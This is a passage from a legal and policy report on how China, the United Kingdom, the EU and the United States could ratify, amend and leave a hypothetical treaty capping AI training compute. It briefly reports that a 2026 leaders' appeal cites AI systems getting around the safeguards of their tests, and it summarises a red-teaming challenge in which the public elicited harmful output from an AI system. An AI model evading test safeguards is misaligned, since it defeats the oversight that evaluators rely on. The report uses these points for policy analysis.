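3. **The Standing Committee's decision**, with any reservation or declaration. The committee must publish the treaty in its bulletin, so American officials can compare the published text with the one they signed.
4. **The instrument of ratification**, signed by the President and countersigned by the foreign minister. A news report that the Standing Committee has voted does not replace it. If the agreement relies on notification instead, the diplomatic note should name the procedure that China completed.
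5. **The domestic rules**, including the State Council's regulations on the cap and chip declarations, standing approval for inspectors to see the named records, and the Hong Kong ordinance.
6. **Written confirmation that the Central Military Commission has ordered the armed forces to comply.** The order itself may be secret, so the confirmation should at least specify that the cap applies to military runs.
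7. **Proof of registration with the United Nations**, which the 1990 law requires the foreign ministry to arrange. It comes after entry into force, so it can confirm China's commitment but cannot be a condition of it.

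## Getting approval in the United Kingdom and the European Union

China's leaders can usually count on their legislature's approval, and American presidents can often choose which votes to seek. Few other governments have as much freedom. Most constitutions now require the legislature to approve at least some kinds of treaty before the government ratifies them. *The Global Evolution of Foreign Relations Law* (Cope, Verdier and Versteeg, 2021) notes that outside the United States, an executive that needs such approval has much less freedom to choose another route.

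Verdier and Versteeg (2015), in *International Law in National Legal Systems*, surveyed 101 countries from 1815 to 2013 and found that states steadily expanded the kinds of treaty that need legislative approval. States also became more likely to let treaties take effect directly as domestic law. In *Separation of Powers, Treaty-Making, and Treaty Withdrawal*, Verdier and Versteeg (2019) suggest that these trends may be connected, because a treaty that takes effect directly can change domestic law, which is normally the legislature's role. They add that many countries still let the executive make some binding agreements alone, but usually restrict its discretion and the agreements' effect in domestic law.

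Cope and colleagues conclude that most countries inherited their treaty-making rules, often from a colonial power. They found that theories in which states choose these rules strategically, to gain credibility abroad or to entrench democracy, explain little of the law today. Much of the Commonwealth inherited the British model, in which ministers make treaties and Parliament changes the law where necessary.

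### What Parliament can do about a treaty

British ministers make treaties under the royal prerogative, the powers that once belonged to the monarch personally. From 1924 they showed most treaties to Parliament before ratifying them, but only by convention. The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 made this a legal duty.

Under the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010, the government lays the signed treaty before both Houses with an explanatory memorandum. The Houses have 21 sitting days to object, counting only days on which both sit. If neither objects, the government may ratify. If only the Lords objects, the government may still ratify after a minister makes a statement explaining why the treaty should go ahead. If the Commons objects, a minister can make a similar statement, but this starts another 21 sitting days in which the Commons can object again, according to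 UK Parliament's *Treaties subject to the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010*. The Act sets no limit on the number of rounds, so a majority of MPs could block a treaty indefinitely by objecting each time.

MPs appear never to have used this power. The Act does not guarantee them a debate or a vote, and the government controls most of the Commons timetable. Cope and colleagues count the United Kingdom among the countries where parliamentary approval is binding, but call it a "borderline case" because a treaty passes if Parliament does nothing.

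Ministers can also avoid the procedure. In exceptional cases, section 22 lets them ratify a treaty without first laying it before Parliament. The Constitution Society's *Parliamentary Scrutiny of Treaties* points out that memoranda of understanding are outside the Act. Ministers could therefore make the example agreement as a political commitment without showing it to Parliament. The Act also excludes treaties that bind on signature, but it covers the binding version of the example agreement, which takes effect only on later notification.

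Parliament's committees have criticised these rules. In September 2025, the Lords International Agreements Committee called the process "a weak and insufficient mechanism for securing meaningful accountability" (Wired-Gov, *Treaty scrutiny in Westminster*, 2025). It complained that the process had changed little since the 1920s, when treaties affected domestic affairs far less. When the Lords debated the committee's report on 16 March 2026, one speaker said it was "frankly impossible" to review a significant treaty in depth in 21 days, and Lord Hannay called Parliament a "backmarker" behind Congress and the European Parliament (Parallel Parliament, *Treaty Scrutiny in Westminster (International Agreements Committee Report)*, 2026).

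A Commons committee went further in January 2024 and asked for a vote on every treaty before ratification. ConservativeHome's *Parliament should play a more active role* (2024) disputed the committee's claim that scrutinising treaties is a core function of Parliament, because treaty-making historically belonged to the Crown. The history is correct, but it doesn't resolve the complaint about time. A committee examining the example agreement would have only the 21 days to take evidence on chip counts, trade secrets and Chinese compliance, write its report, and leave both Houses time to debate it.

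### Why a British cap needs an act

A treaty does not change the law in the United Kingdom until Parliament legislates. The country's highest court applied this rule in 1989, after the International Tin Council, an intergovernmental body, had collapsed with large debts. Its creditors tried to recover the money from the member governments, including Britain's, but the court refused to enforce rights that existed only in a treaty Parliament had not enacted.

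The Supreme Court explained the principle in *R (Miller) v Secretary of State for Exiting the European Union* (2017). After the 2016 referendum, the government planned to use the prerogative to give formal notice of withdrawal from the EU. Gina Miller argued that this required an act of Parliament, and the Court agreed by eight votes to three. Ministers may make and unmake treaties without Parliament because doing so does not normally change domestic law, but leaving the EU would have removed a source of British law and the rights that people held under it. Parliament passed the necessary act within two months of the ruling.

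Ministers can therefore promise China a training cap under the prerogative, but they cannot impose one on a developer in London that way. If they ratified the treaty without an act of Parliament, the developer could lawfully carry out a training run of 3×10²⁶ FLOP, which would put the United Kingdom in breach.

Parliament has a good model in the Chemical Weapons Act 1996. It passed the Act in April, the month before the government ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, so the government had its domestic powers from the start. Under the Act, a minister rather than a judge authorises international inspectors to enter, and no court may question the authorisation until the inspection is over. A British inspection could therefore meet a 48-hour deadline more easily than one in Texas that needs a warrant.

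An AI act would have to deal with a problem that chemical plants do not raise, because people in the United Kingdom can direct a training run on chips in another country. If the cap applied only to chips on British soil, researchers at Google DeepMind's London headquarters could lawfully exceed it by using chips in a state that had not joined. The act should therefore cover anyone in the United Kingdom who directs a run, wherever the chips are.

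### How soon the United Kingdom could join

If ministers sign the example agreement on Monday 11 January 2027 and lay it before Parliament the same day, the 21st sitting day would be 23 February, assuming both Houses sit four days a week and take a week off in mid-February. The government could then ratify on 24 February. If it used section 22, it could ratify on the day of signature.

Passing the act would probably take longer. The 2023 treaty with Rwanda, under which Britain planned to send asylum seekers there, is a useful guide because the government treated the accompanying bill as urgent. Ministers signed the treaty on 5 December 2023, laid it before Parliament the next day and introduced the bill the day after that. In January the Lords voted by 214 to 171 that the government should not ratify until Rwanda had put the promised protections in place. The government still ratified the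 treaty on 25 April 2024, the day the bill became law and 142 days after signing.

At the same pace, the United Kingdom could ratify the example agreement on 2 June 2027. If the agreement binds a new member as soon as it ratifies, that is the earliest realistic date for the United Kingdom to be bound. Even that is optimistic, because the Rwanda bill was short and did not have to set up a regulator. In 2025 the agreement to hand the Chagos Islands to Mauritius completed its 21 sitting days about six weeks after signature, but eight months after signature its implementing bill was still not law. The House's *Our Parliament has little influence over UK treaties*, an article on PoliticsHome, uses the Chagos agreement to argue for reform.

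### How the European Union concludes a treaty

The European Union can make treaties in its own name, and these bind its 27 member states as well as its institutions. The example agreement would need a small change before the EU could join, because it admits only other "states". The Paris climate agreement dealt with the same problem by admitting "regional economic integration organizations" and requiring them to declare which subjects they, rather than their members, have power over.

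Article 218 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union sets out how the EU makes international agreements. The European Commission, the EU's executive, normally asks for permission to negotiate. The Council, made up of national ministers, grants it and may attach instructions. Once there is a text, the Council authorises its signing. The Council must then obtain the European Parliament's consent for several kinds of agreement, including those that set up joint institutions and those in fields where Parliament shares the power to legislate. The example agreement probably qualifies on both grounds. Parliament decides by a majority of the votes cast and cannot amend the text. The Council then concludes the agreement, which is the EU's equivalent of ratification.

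The EU has already taken these steps for one AI treaty, a human rights convention drawn up by the Council of Europe, which is a separate organisation of 46 countries, including all the EU's members. Eunews reports who signed for the EU, and European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the parliamentary vote.

| Step | Who decides | The AI convention |
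|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Council | November 2022 |
| Signature | Council | 5 September 2024, by Commission Vice-President Věra Jourová |
| Consent | European Parliament | 2026, by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions |
| Conclusion | Council | EU ratified on 15 May 2026 |

The EU therefore needed 20 months after signature for a convention that met little opposition. It moved much faster on the Paris Agreement, signing in April 2016 and ratifying 166 days later, in October. If it signed the example agreement on 11 January 2027 and matched that pace, it would ratify on 26 June.

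Most agreements need only a qualified majority in the Council, at least 15 of the 27 governments representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. But the Council must be unanimous if the agreement mainly concerns foreign and security policy, and an agreement that concerns only that policy does not need Parliament's consent. The arms control label could therefore matter more in the EU than in the United States. If the Council treated the example agreement as a security pact, a single government could veto it.

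Before the EU concludes an agreement, any member state, the Council, the Commission or Parliament can ask the EU's Court of Justice whether the text is compatible with the EU treaties. If the Court finds that it isn't, the agreement cannot enter into force for the EU unless the agreement or the treaties are changed. In 2014 the Court rejected the terms for the EU to join the European Convention on Human Rights, and the EU had still not joined a decade later. A company could not request an opinion on the example agreement, but a government that had opposed the cap in the Council could, and its request might delay the agreement by a year or more.

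Article 218 does not apply to political commitments, but the Commission still cannot make them alone. In 2016 the Court annulled the Commission's decision to sign a non-binding memorandum with Switzerland without the Council's approval.

A public appeal requires much less formality than a treaty. On 21 September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). The text of the call refers to recent cases in which AI systems got around the safeguards of their tests (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026) followed on 9 November and refers to a "common responsibility" for safe and secure AI. These appeals show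 some political interest in international oversight, but neither is a treaty, and no parliament had to approve them.

### Who has power over a training cap

The EU may act only where its members have given it power. It regulates AI mainly through its power over the internal market, on which it based the AI Act of 2024. Since a 1971 case about lorry drivers' hours, the Court of Justice has held that once the EU has adopted common rules, its members may not make international agreements that would affect them. The Commission could argue that an agreement to cap training would affect the AI Act, and that the EU alone should therefore conclude it.

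The AI Act sets a compute threshold that triggers extra duties for developers, but it doesn't cap training. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the example agreement's limit. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. A company that met these duties could train a model with 10²⁷ FLOP and sell it in Europe.

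The Commission can fine a developer that breaks these rules up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. During Ireland's presidency of the Council in the second half of 2026, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said the EU had begun its first enforcement actions by asking providers of advanced models for safety information, according to UA.News' *Dublin declaration on developing sovereign AI in the EU presented*. The Commission would therefore have some staff and records for promise (a). It would also have a useful counting rule, because the threshold covers all the computation used to train a model, so a developer cannot avoid it by splitting training into stages.

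A member state that wanted to keep control could point out that the AI Act mostly regulates models that developers put on the European market. The Act exempts research and development before that point, which usually includes training runs. The state could also cite the Court's 2000 ruling that a broad ban on tobacco advertising exceeded the EU's internal-market power because much of the ban did nothing to help trade between members. The Commission would reply that 27 different training limits would push developers from one country to another and split the market. The Commission probably has the better case on whether the EU can limit commercial training, but its claim that only the EU may do so is less secure.

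The EU can't promise that its members' armed forces will obey the cap. Under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, national security remains "the sole responsibility of each Member State", and the AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. But a government cannot use these provisions to remove the whole subject from EU law. In 2020 the Court of Justice held that EU privacy law still applied when governments made telephone companies keep or hand over data for security reasons. By the same reasoning, a limit on a commercial developer could remain within the EU's powers even if its purpose was to prevent a military threat, although a limit on France's own military training runs would not.

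### Mixed agreements and the deal with Canada

When an agreement covers both the EU's powers and those of its member states, they can all become parties to it, in what is called a mixed agreement. The example agreement would almost certainly be mixed, because promise (a) also covers the armed forces. Each member state would then have to approve it under its own constitution as well.

The EU's trade agreement with Canada shows how slow approval can be. In October 2016 the parliament of Wallonia, a Belgian region of about 3.6 million people, would not let Belgium sign, which held up the EU. Wallonia's parliament relented after Belgium promised, among other things, to ask the Court of Justice about the agreement's tribunals for investors. The EU and Canada signed on 30 October. The Court approved the tribunals in 2019, but by 2025 ten member states had still not ratified the agreement.

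Most of the agreement has nevertheless applied since September 2017, because Article 218 lets the Council apply an agreement provisionally before everyone has ratified it. The Council left out the investor tribunals and other provisions that needed the member states' approval. The parties must carry out the provisions that apply provisionally, but either can normally end provisional application by notifying the other that it does not intend to join. Cyprus's parliament voted against the agreement in 2020, but provisional application continued because the government never formally notified the EU that it would not ratify.

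Under the example agreement, the EU could in the same way apply the commercial part of the cap before all 27 governments had approved the military part. China would have to accept that military runs in Europe remained uncapped until then, perhaps for years. The EU would also need a regulation to make companies obey the cap. The AI Act took more than three years to go from the Commission's proposal in April 2021 to entry into force in August 2024, so applying the agreement provisionally from the day of signature could leave the EU with a duty it had no power to enforce.

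Mixed agreements can also include inspections. In September 1998, the EU's members without nuclear weapons and Euratom, the European nuclear community that runs its own inspections, signed an Additional Protocol with the International Atomic Energy Agency. The protocol took effect in April 2004, after every party had completed its procedures. That took about five and a half years, longer than the example agreement would last.

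Negotiators could shorten the wait by splitting the text. After the Court ruled in 2017 that the EU could not conclude a broad agreement with Singapore without its member states, the EU moved the investment provisions that needed their approval into a separate agreement. The trade agreement needed only the approval of the EU's institutions and entered into force in November 2019. Those institutions could likewise approve a cap on commercial training by themselves, with a second agreement covering military runs. Negotiators could also let the EU and its members join separately, as they did under the Paris Agreement, which the EU ratified before many of its members.

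A delay in approval matters more where there are more chips. UA.News puts Europe's share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 5 per cent and the United States' share at about 75 per cent. The United States and China could reasonably start without the EU, as long as developers could not quickly move their largest training runs there.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The convention that the EU ratified in May 2026 is the first binding international treaty devoted to AI. It requires parties to make the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories, including the EU, the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Japan, but not China. A Council of Europe leaflet counts all the G7 countries among the signatories, but France, Germany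 and Italy did not sign separately and take part only through the EU. Only four of the Council of Europe's 46 members, Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye, have neither signed nor take part through the EU.

The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. In September 2026 the EU's was still the only one, according to *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business publication Portfolio. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification does not count towards the three. The convention enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period, so even if four more signatories had ratified that September, it could not have taken effect before 1 January 2027.

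Portfolio discusses an explanation by the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the convention "expressive hard law". Governments gain a reputation for supporting binding AI rules when they sign, while ratification may require a parliamentary vote and new domestic law. Once the convention entered into force, the parties would also start meeting to interpret it and follow its implementation, and some governments may prefer to delay that. The United Kingdom signed on the first day, 5 September 2024, but the 2010 Act never requires ministers to put a signed treaty forward for ratification.

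The convention requires much less of governments than a training cap would. The Council of Europe explains that parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still respect international law. It does not cover national defence, nor does it cover research and development unless testing an AI system could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Most frontier training runs would therefore fall outside it. A conference of the parties reviews how governments carry out the convention, but the convention does not authorise inspectors to enter data centres.

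Parties may apply the convention's obligations directly to private companies or deal with them through other suitable measures. Norway chose the first option and Ukraine the second. The EU declared that it would apply the convention to companies through the AI Act, which it had already enacted.

*Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026), the Berlin research institute GPPi's study of the negotiations, describes the text as a mixture of binding commitments and trade-offs made to reach consensus. Excluding defence probably also made European approval easier, because the EU could join without any of its members signing separately. A training cap with the same exclusion would be simpler for the EU to conclude, but exempting military runs would leave a loophole.

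## Changing the limit and leaving the agreement

Even if every government approved the example agreement, its cap would restrain developers less each year as training methods improved. The joint technical body would have to cut the cap by two-thirds every year just to hold capability steady, given the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues cite.

Lowering the cap alone would also weaken the inspections, because an undeclared site could reach the lower cap sooner. The table uses the earlier assumption of 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip.

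| Years after the start | Cap that holds capability steady (FLOP) | Time for 10,000 chips to reach it | Declaration threshold that would keep the time at 290 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 290 days | 10,000 chips |
| 1 | 3.3×10²⁵ | 96 days | 3,300 chips |
| 2 | 1.1×10²⁵ | 32 days | 1,100 chips |
| 3 | 3.7×10²⁴ | 11 days | 370 chips |
| 5 | 4.1×10²³ | 1.2 days | 41 chips |

The example agreement lets the technical body lower the cap but not the threshold for declaring sites. After three years of cuts, a site below that threshold could complete a training run above the cap in 11 days. If the threshold fell too, officials would be inspecting university departments by the fifth year. A legislature that had approved rules for a few large companies might reasonably want another vote before those inspections began.

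### Three ways to change the cap

The slowest way to change the limit is a formal amendment, which each state must accept much as it accepted the original. Hathaway notes in *Treaties' End* that once the Senate has consented to a treaty, the President may not amend it without going back to the Senate, unless the Senate specified the change. Amending an agreement that Congress approved by statute would require another statute, unless the first authorised changes within a stated range.

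Limits can change faster if an adjustment binds every state that doesn't object by a deadline. Under the 1946 whaling convention, three-quarters of the members voting can change the catch limits, and a member that objects in time is exempt. When the members voted in 1982 to stop commercial whaling, Norway objected, and it still hunts whales without breaching the convention. An AI cap with this rule could keep pace with better training methods, but a government could opt out when a cut hurt its own developers. If the agreement has two main parties, an objection by either should therefore leave the old cap in place for both.

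The fastest way to change the limit is to let a technical body decide, as the example agreement does. But its decision may have no force in domestic courts, as a dispute over the Montreal Protocol showed.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Adding a new chemical requires a formal amendment, such as the Kigali Amendment. The parties can speed up the phase-out of a listed chemical by adopting an "adjustment", which needs a two-thirds vote if they cannot reach consensus and binds even the countries that voted against it. They also take less formal "decisions" on how to apply the Protocol.

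Some of those decisions concerned methyl bromide, a pesticide that American farmers used on strawberries and tomatoes. Developed countries had to stop producing and importing it by 2005, except for uses the parties agreed were critical. The parties approved an amount for American growers on conditions that included taking account of existing stocks. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for allowing more new production than those conditions permitted. The group argued that the conditions were part of American law, because the Clean Air Act allowed exemptions only "to the extent consistent with the Montreal Protocol".

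In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), the federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the agency. The Senate had consented to the Protocol and Congress had implemented it, but neither had approved the later decisions. If those decisions were law, Congress would have handed lawmaking power to an international body, and the court doubted that the Constitution allows that. It treated the decisions as political commitments, which governments enforce through negotiation.

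Suppose the technical body lowers the example agreement's cap to 3.3×10²⁵ FLOP, and the Texas company then starts a run of 5×10²⁵. If the American statute still sets the cap at 10²⁶, the run is lawful under American law, even though it puts the United States in breach of the agreement. A clause in the statute requiring companies to obey "the Agreement as the technical body may revise it" would raise the same constitutional doubt that the court saw in *NRDC*.

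Congress used a safer method for ozone in another section of the Clean Air Act, which requires the EPA to speed up its own phase-out of a chemical if the parties speed up the Protocol's schedule for it. An American agency then makes the binding rule on Congress's instructions, and companies can challenge it in court. An AI statute could likewise instruct an agency to adopt any new cap the parties set between, say, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP.

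Other governments would need different approvals for each method.

| | Formal amendment | Adjustment unless a state objects | Decision by the technical body |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The Senate or Congress again | The President decides whether to object; an agency issues a rule | The President instructs the American member; an agency issues a rule |
| China | The same procedure as for the original agreement | Unclear, unless the Standing Committee settles it when it ratifies | Probably the State Council, which would also change the domestic rules |
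| United Kingdom | 21 sitting days in Parliament if ministers must ratify | Ministers decide whether to object | Ministers, who could change the cap by regulation if the act allowed it |
| European Union | The Council, usually with Parliament's consent | The Council can authorise the Commission to accept | The Council sets the EU's position |

In every case, the legislature can approve a range of future changes when it approves the agreement.

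### When to raise the cap

The parties might also want to raise the cap if researchers learned to make stronger systems safe. Finke examines what should trigger such a change in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China have signed a cap on training computation, while a few states outside the agreement could still develop frontier AI. Finke surveyed nuclear, naval, biological and environmental treaties and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. Their exit clauses mainly deal with a state that wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose.

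A condition for raising the cap should track the risk, and both sides should be able to verify it. Finke shows that these aims conflict. Everyone can verify that five years have passed, but the date doesn't measure safety, and developers could spend the last months preparing for the cap to end. Progress in safety research is a better measure of risk, but it is hard to judge. In one test that Finke describes, people spent about 3,000 hours trying to get an AI system to produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developer opened a similar challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A period without AI accidents would be weak evidence of safety, and someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an accident on purpose.

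Finke therefore recommends setting the conditions later. The cap would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe damage to society. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. The plan would fit the example agreement's five-year term. However, either government could reject every proposal and let the cap lapse.

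Finke would let a party withdraw earlier, on four months' notice, if extraordinary events justified it. The notice period is based on how long it takes to build a data centre. If a state outside the agreement acquired enough chips for a training run at the cap and began building, the parties would need to leave in time to stay ahead. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, and the fastest planned site of a gigawatt or more should take twelve. Most of 86 earlier agreements required longer notice, with four months at the 28th percentile.

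Four months' notice seems too short as a general rule for the example agreement. The United States and China have more to fear from each other than from a third state. A government that had quietly prepared its data and code could finish a training run above the limit at a 100,000-chip site about a month after its notice expired. The other government would be free to train too, but might not have prepared. Scher and colleagues propose twelve months. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outside state had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

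### Leaving under international law

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may leave a treaty as the text provides, or at any time if all the parties agree (Article 54). If the text has no exit clause, a state may leave only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it (Article 56), and it must give twelve months' notice. The example agreement has a five-year term and no exit clause, so neither government could safely assume it may leave early.

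A state can also end a treaty if the other party commits a material breach, or if circumstances change fundamentally in a way the parties did not foresee. Finke suggests that the second ground might apply if an outside state came close to overtaking the parties. That argument would probably fail, because two countries negotiating a cap can foresee that a third may catch up. The International Court of Justice has also interpreted this ground narrowly. In 1997 it rejected Hungary's argument that political and economic changes after communism justified ending a treaty with Czechoslovakia on building dams.

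A head of state can give notice of withdrawal without proving any further authority, just as he can ratify a treaty. China would therefore normally treat an American President's notice as valid, even if Congress objected. The Vienna Convention also lets a state revoke its notice before it takes effect. In 1993 North Korea gave notice of withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and reversed course before the notice period ended, although it announced its withdrawal again in 2003. A long notice period would give a new President, or a legislature that opposed withdrawal, time to stop it.

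### Who may take the United States out

The US Constitution sets out how the President makes treaties but not how to end them. The Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026) traces how practice has shifted towards the President. In 1798 Congress ended four treaties with France by statute. During the nineteenth century, Congress or the Senate usually authorised an exit or approved it afterwards. In 1899 William McKinley's administration ended parts of a commercial treaty with Switzerland on its own, and over the twentieth century it became the norm for the President to act alone.

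The Supreme Court has considered the question only once, in *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979). Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued after President Jimmy Carter announced that he would end the defence treaty with Taiwan as part of establishing relations with Beijing. They won in the trial court and lost on appeal, and the Supreme Court then ordered the case dismissed without deciding who was right. Four justices called it a political question. Justice Lewis Powell cast a fifth vote for dismissal, but only because he thought the suit was premature when Congress had taken no formal action against Carter's decision. He wrote that the Court would have had a duty to resolve the dispute if Congress had acted.

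Congress has since come closer to creating the dispute Powell described. A 2019 law required the President to notify Congress 120 days before leaving the Treaty on Open Skies, which allowed members to fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. The Trump administration gave the other parties notice in 2020 without waiting 120 days. In an opinion that year, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel defended the administration's action, claiming that only the President has the power to withdraw and that Congress cannot restrict it. According to the Congressional Research Service, earlier administrations had claimed only that the President could act when Congress had not restricted him. The opinion does not bind courts or Congress, but executive officials have historically treated such opinions as binding.

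In December 2023 Congress passed what appears to be the first statute barring a President from leaving a treaty on his own. Section 1250A of the defence act for 2024 forbids him to suspend, end or withdraw from the North Atlantic Treaty, which created NATO, unless two-thirds of the senators present consent or Congress passes an act. It also bars him from spending money on an unauthorised withdrawal and requires him to notify the foreign affairs committees at least 180 days before taking any of these steps.

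A court would probably be more willing to consider a breach of this statute than the Supreme Court was to decide *Goldwater*. In 2012, in a case about how passports record births in Jerusalem, the Supreme Court held that judges can decide whether a statute unconstitutionally restricts the President's foreign affairs powers. *Congressional and Supreme Court Restraints on Treaty Termination* (2023) reports that Curtis Bradley and Jack Goldsmith argued, while Congress was debating a NATO bill in 2019, that a ban on withdrawal would make the President's power to leave "much less certain" and a ruling on the merits more likely.

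But a plaintiff can sue only over a concrete injury of its own, and courts usually hold that members of Congress who lose a say in a treaty share that injury with the whole institution. When 32 House members challenged George W. Bush's withdrawal from the ABM Treaty, a court dismissed their case partly for this reason. A suit authorised by the House or Senate would have a better chance. The Senate's version of the NATO bill included a procedure for such a suit, but the final text did not. A private plaintiff might be a foreign official who could lose a NATO visa, or a company that benefits from simpler rules on defence contracts. Executive Functions describes the NATO statute as lawful but probably unenforceable in federal court.

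A plaintiff would be even harder to find for the example agreement. The Texas company would gain from an American withdrawal, so it would have no reason to challenge one. A manufacturer of inspection equipment might lose sales, but a court could find that loss too indirect to give it standing.

Congress may have more control if it approves the agreement by statute. Hathaway thinks it can then limit withdrawal to stated circumstances or require a new statute first. It probably cannot reserve the decision for a vote of the two houses that bypasses the President, because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress must follow the full lawmaking procedure to change legal rights. Leynov gives the President more freedom, arguing in *Unilateral Executive Withdrawal from Congressional-Executive Agreements* that only the President can tell foreign governments that the United States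 is leaving, and that Congress may not unduly restrict him. Neither view is secure, because no court has ruled on a statute that limits withdrawal.

### Paris and the climate convention

Barack Obama joined the Paris climate agreement in 2016 without asking Congress for a vote. Donald Trump's first withdrawal took more than three years, because the agreement barred notice of withdrawal during its first three years and then required a year's wait. The withdrawal took effect in November 2020, the day after the presidential election he lost. Joe Biden applied to rejoin on his first day in office, and the United States was a party again on 19 February 2021. Trump ordered a second withdrawal on his first day back in January 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

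Senate consent did not stop Bush or Trump from withdrawing from treaties. Bush left the ABM Treaty, which the Senate had approved 88–2. The Senate also consented, in October 1992, to the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the parent treaty of the Paris Agreement. No later vote of the Senate or Congress approved leaving the convention, but Executive Functions lists it among the agreements from which Trump has withdrawn in his second term. Sending the Paris Agreement to the Senate, as people often say Obama should have done, would therefore not necessarily have kept the United States in it.

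The United States did stay in the convention for more than thirty years, including Trump's first term, whereas it joined and left the Paris Agreement twice in under ten. The Senate's consent may have helped, but the convention also required much less. It set no binding national limits on emissions, so a President who disliked climate policy had little reason to leave.

Senate consent may make it easier to rejoin an agreement after leaving it. The law professor Jean Galbraith argued in *Rejoining Treaties* (2020) that a President can rejoin a treaty under the Senate's original resolution, without a new vote. No court has tested that argument.

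### Do treaties last longer?

One treaty is weak evidence in either direction. In *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, Nyarko (2019) compared 7,966 American agreements concluded between 1982 and 2012. He used survival analysis, which estimates the chance that an agreement is still in force at each age and can include agreements that had not ended when the study did. He counted an agreement as ended when it disappeared from *Treaties in Force*, the State Department's list of current agreements. He also accounted for subject, partner country, President and whether the President's party controlled Congress.

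He found that treaties last longer than comparable executive agreements. In his working paper, he attributes this to the political difficulty of winning Senate consent. A President who seeks consent despite that difficulty shows other governments that he is serious, and abolishing the treaty route would remove this way of signalling commitment.

Koremenos (2019) replied in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* that the study leaves out how long the parties meant each agreement to last. Many executive agreements have fixed terms. The United States made four food agreements with Taiwan in about a decade, each covering different goods and quantities. Nyarko's measure counts the end of each one as a death, although the two governments were cooperating throughout. If the example agreement restrained both countries for exactly five years and then expired, its expiry would also count as a death.

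Koremenos checked this against a random sample of 234 international agreements, 76 of which included the United States. Among those 76, executive agreements were far more likely than treaties to have fixed terms and to cover subjects with uncertain future gains and losses. Selection could therefore explain part of Nyarko's result. Negotiators may choose executive agreements for subjects that need frequent revision, and presidents may send the Senate mainly agreements that already have broad support and would probably last in any form.

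A fixed term can even make an agreement possible. In the 1962 coffee agreement, exporting countries accepted limits on their sales. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers expected to grow. They agreed to a limited term and renegotiated the shares later. By 1983, Brazil's share had fallen from 39.2 to 30.8 per cent. The United States and China would face a similar problem, since neither knows which of them a cap would favour in ten years.

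Nyarko's finding also helps little in choosing between approval by the Senate and approval by both houses of Congress for the example agreement. Many of the executive agreements in his data rest on broad statutes that Congress passed in advance, so Congress never voted on the individual texts. Hathaway considers executive agreements adequate substitutes for treaties only if Congress approves them after negotiation. An agreement that both houses had debated and approved might well last longer than a routine agreement to sell food.

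### What remains after withdrawal

A President's withdrawal from an agreement doesn't repeal the statute that implements it. Hathaway, Leynov and the Congressional Research Service agree on this general rule, which follows from *Chadha*. Leynov would make a narrow exception for a statute that no longer applies to anything once the United States has withdrawn.

The example agreement's statute would contain both kinds of provision. The section that lets Chinese inspectors into American data centres would have no purpose after withdrawal, and its warrant procedure would require officials to show that the agreement is in force. But the section that bans training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP could operate without the agreement. Unless Congress had made this section conditional on the agreement, the Texas company would still have to obey the cap after China was free to exceed it.

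Putting the cap in a statute gives Congress a more reliable way to influence withdrawal than forbidding it. Even if the Justice Department is right that only the President may withdraw, Congress can regulate American companies under its commerce power. A President who wanted to leave the agreement to release developers from the cap would first have to persuade Congress to repeal it.

The president could instead decline to enforce the ban, and courts rarely order the executive to prosecute. But federal prosecutors normally have five years to bring charges, so a later administration could still prosecute company executives for a training run that an earlier one had tolerated.

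### Clauses for the example agreement

The agreement needs a clause for lowering the cap:

> The technical body may lower the cap once a year, to no less than one third of its previous level. The threshold for declaring sites shall fall in the same proportion. The new figures shall bind both Parties after 120 days unless either objects within the first 60. Neither figure may fall below one tenth of its original level without an amendment.

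The link between the two figures prevents a lower cap from making undeclared sites more dangerous. The 120 days give an American agency time to issue its rule, so the country doesn't take on a duty it cannot enforce. The floor of 10²⁵ FLOP and 1,000 chips protects small owners from a burden that no legislature approved. If methods improved threefold each year, the cap would reach the floor in the third year, and the two governments would then need new approval for deeper cuts.

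A second clause deals with raising the cap and extending the term:

> Only an amendment may raise the cap. The Agreement shall last five years, and the Parties may extend it once, for up to two years.

The first sentence protects the technical body from developers who want a higher cap. The extension gives the parties time to finish negotiating a successor. New START also allowed one extension and expired without a replacement, so negotiations should begin well before the fifth year.

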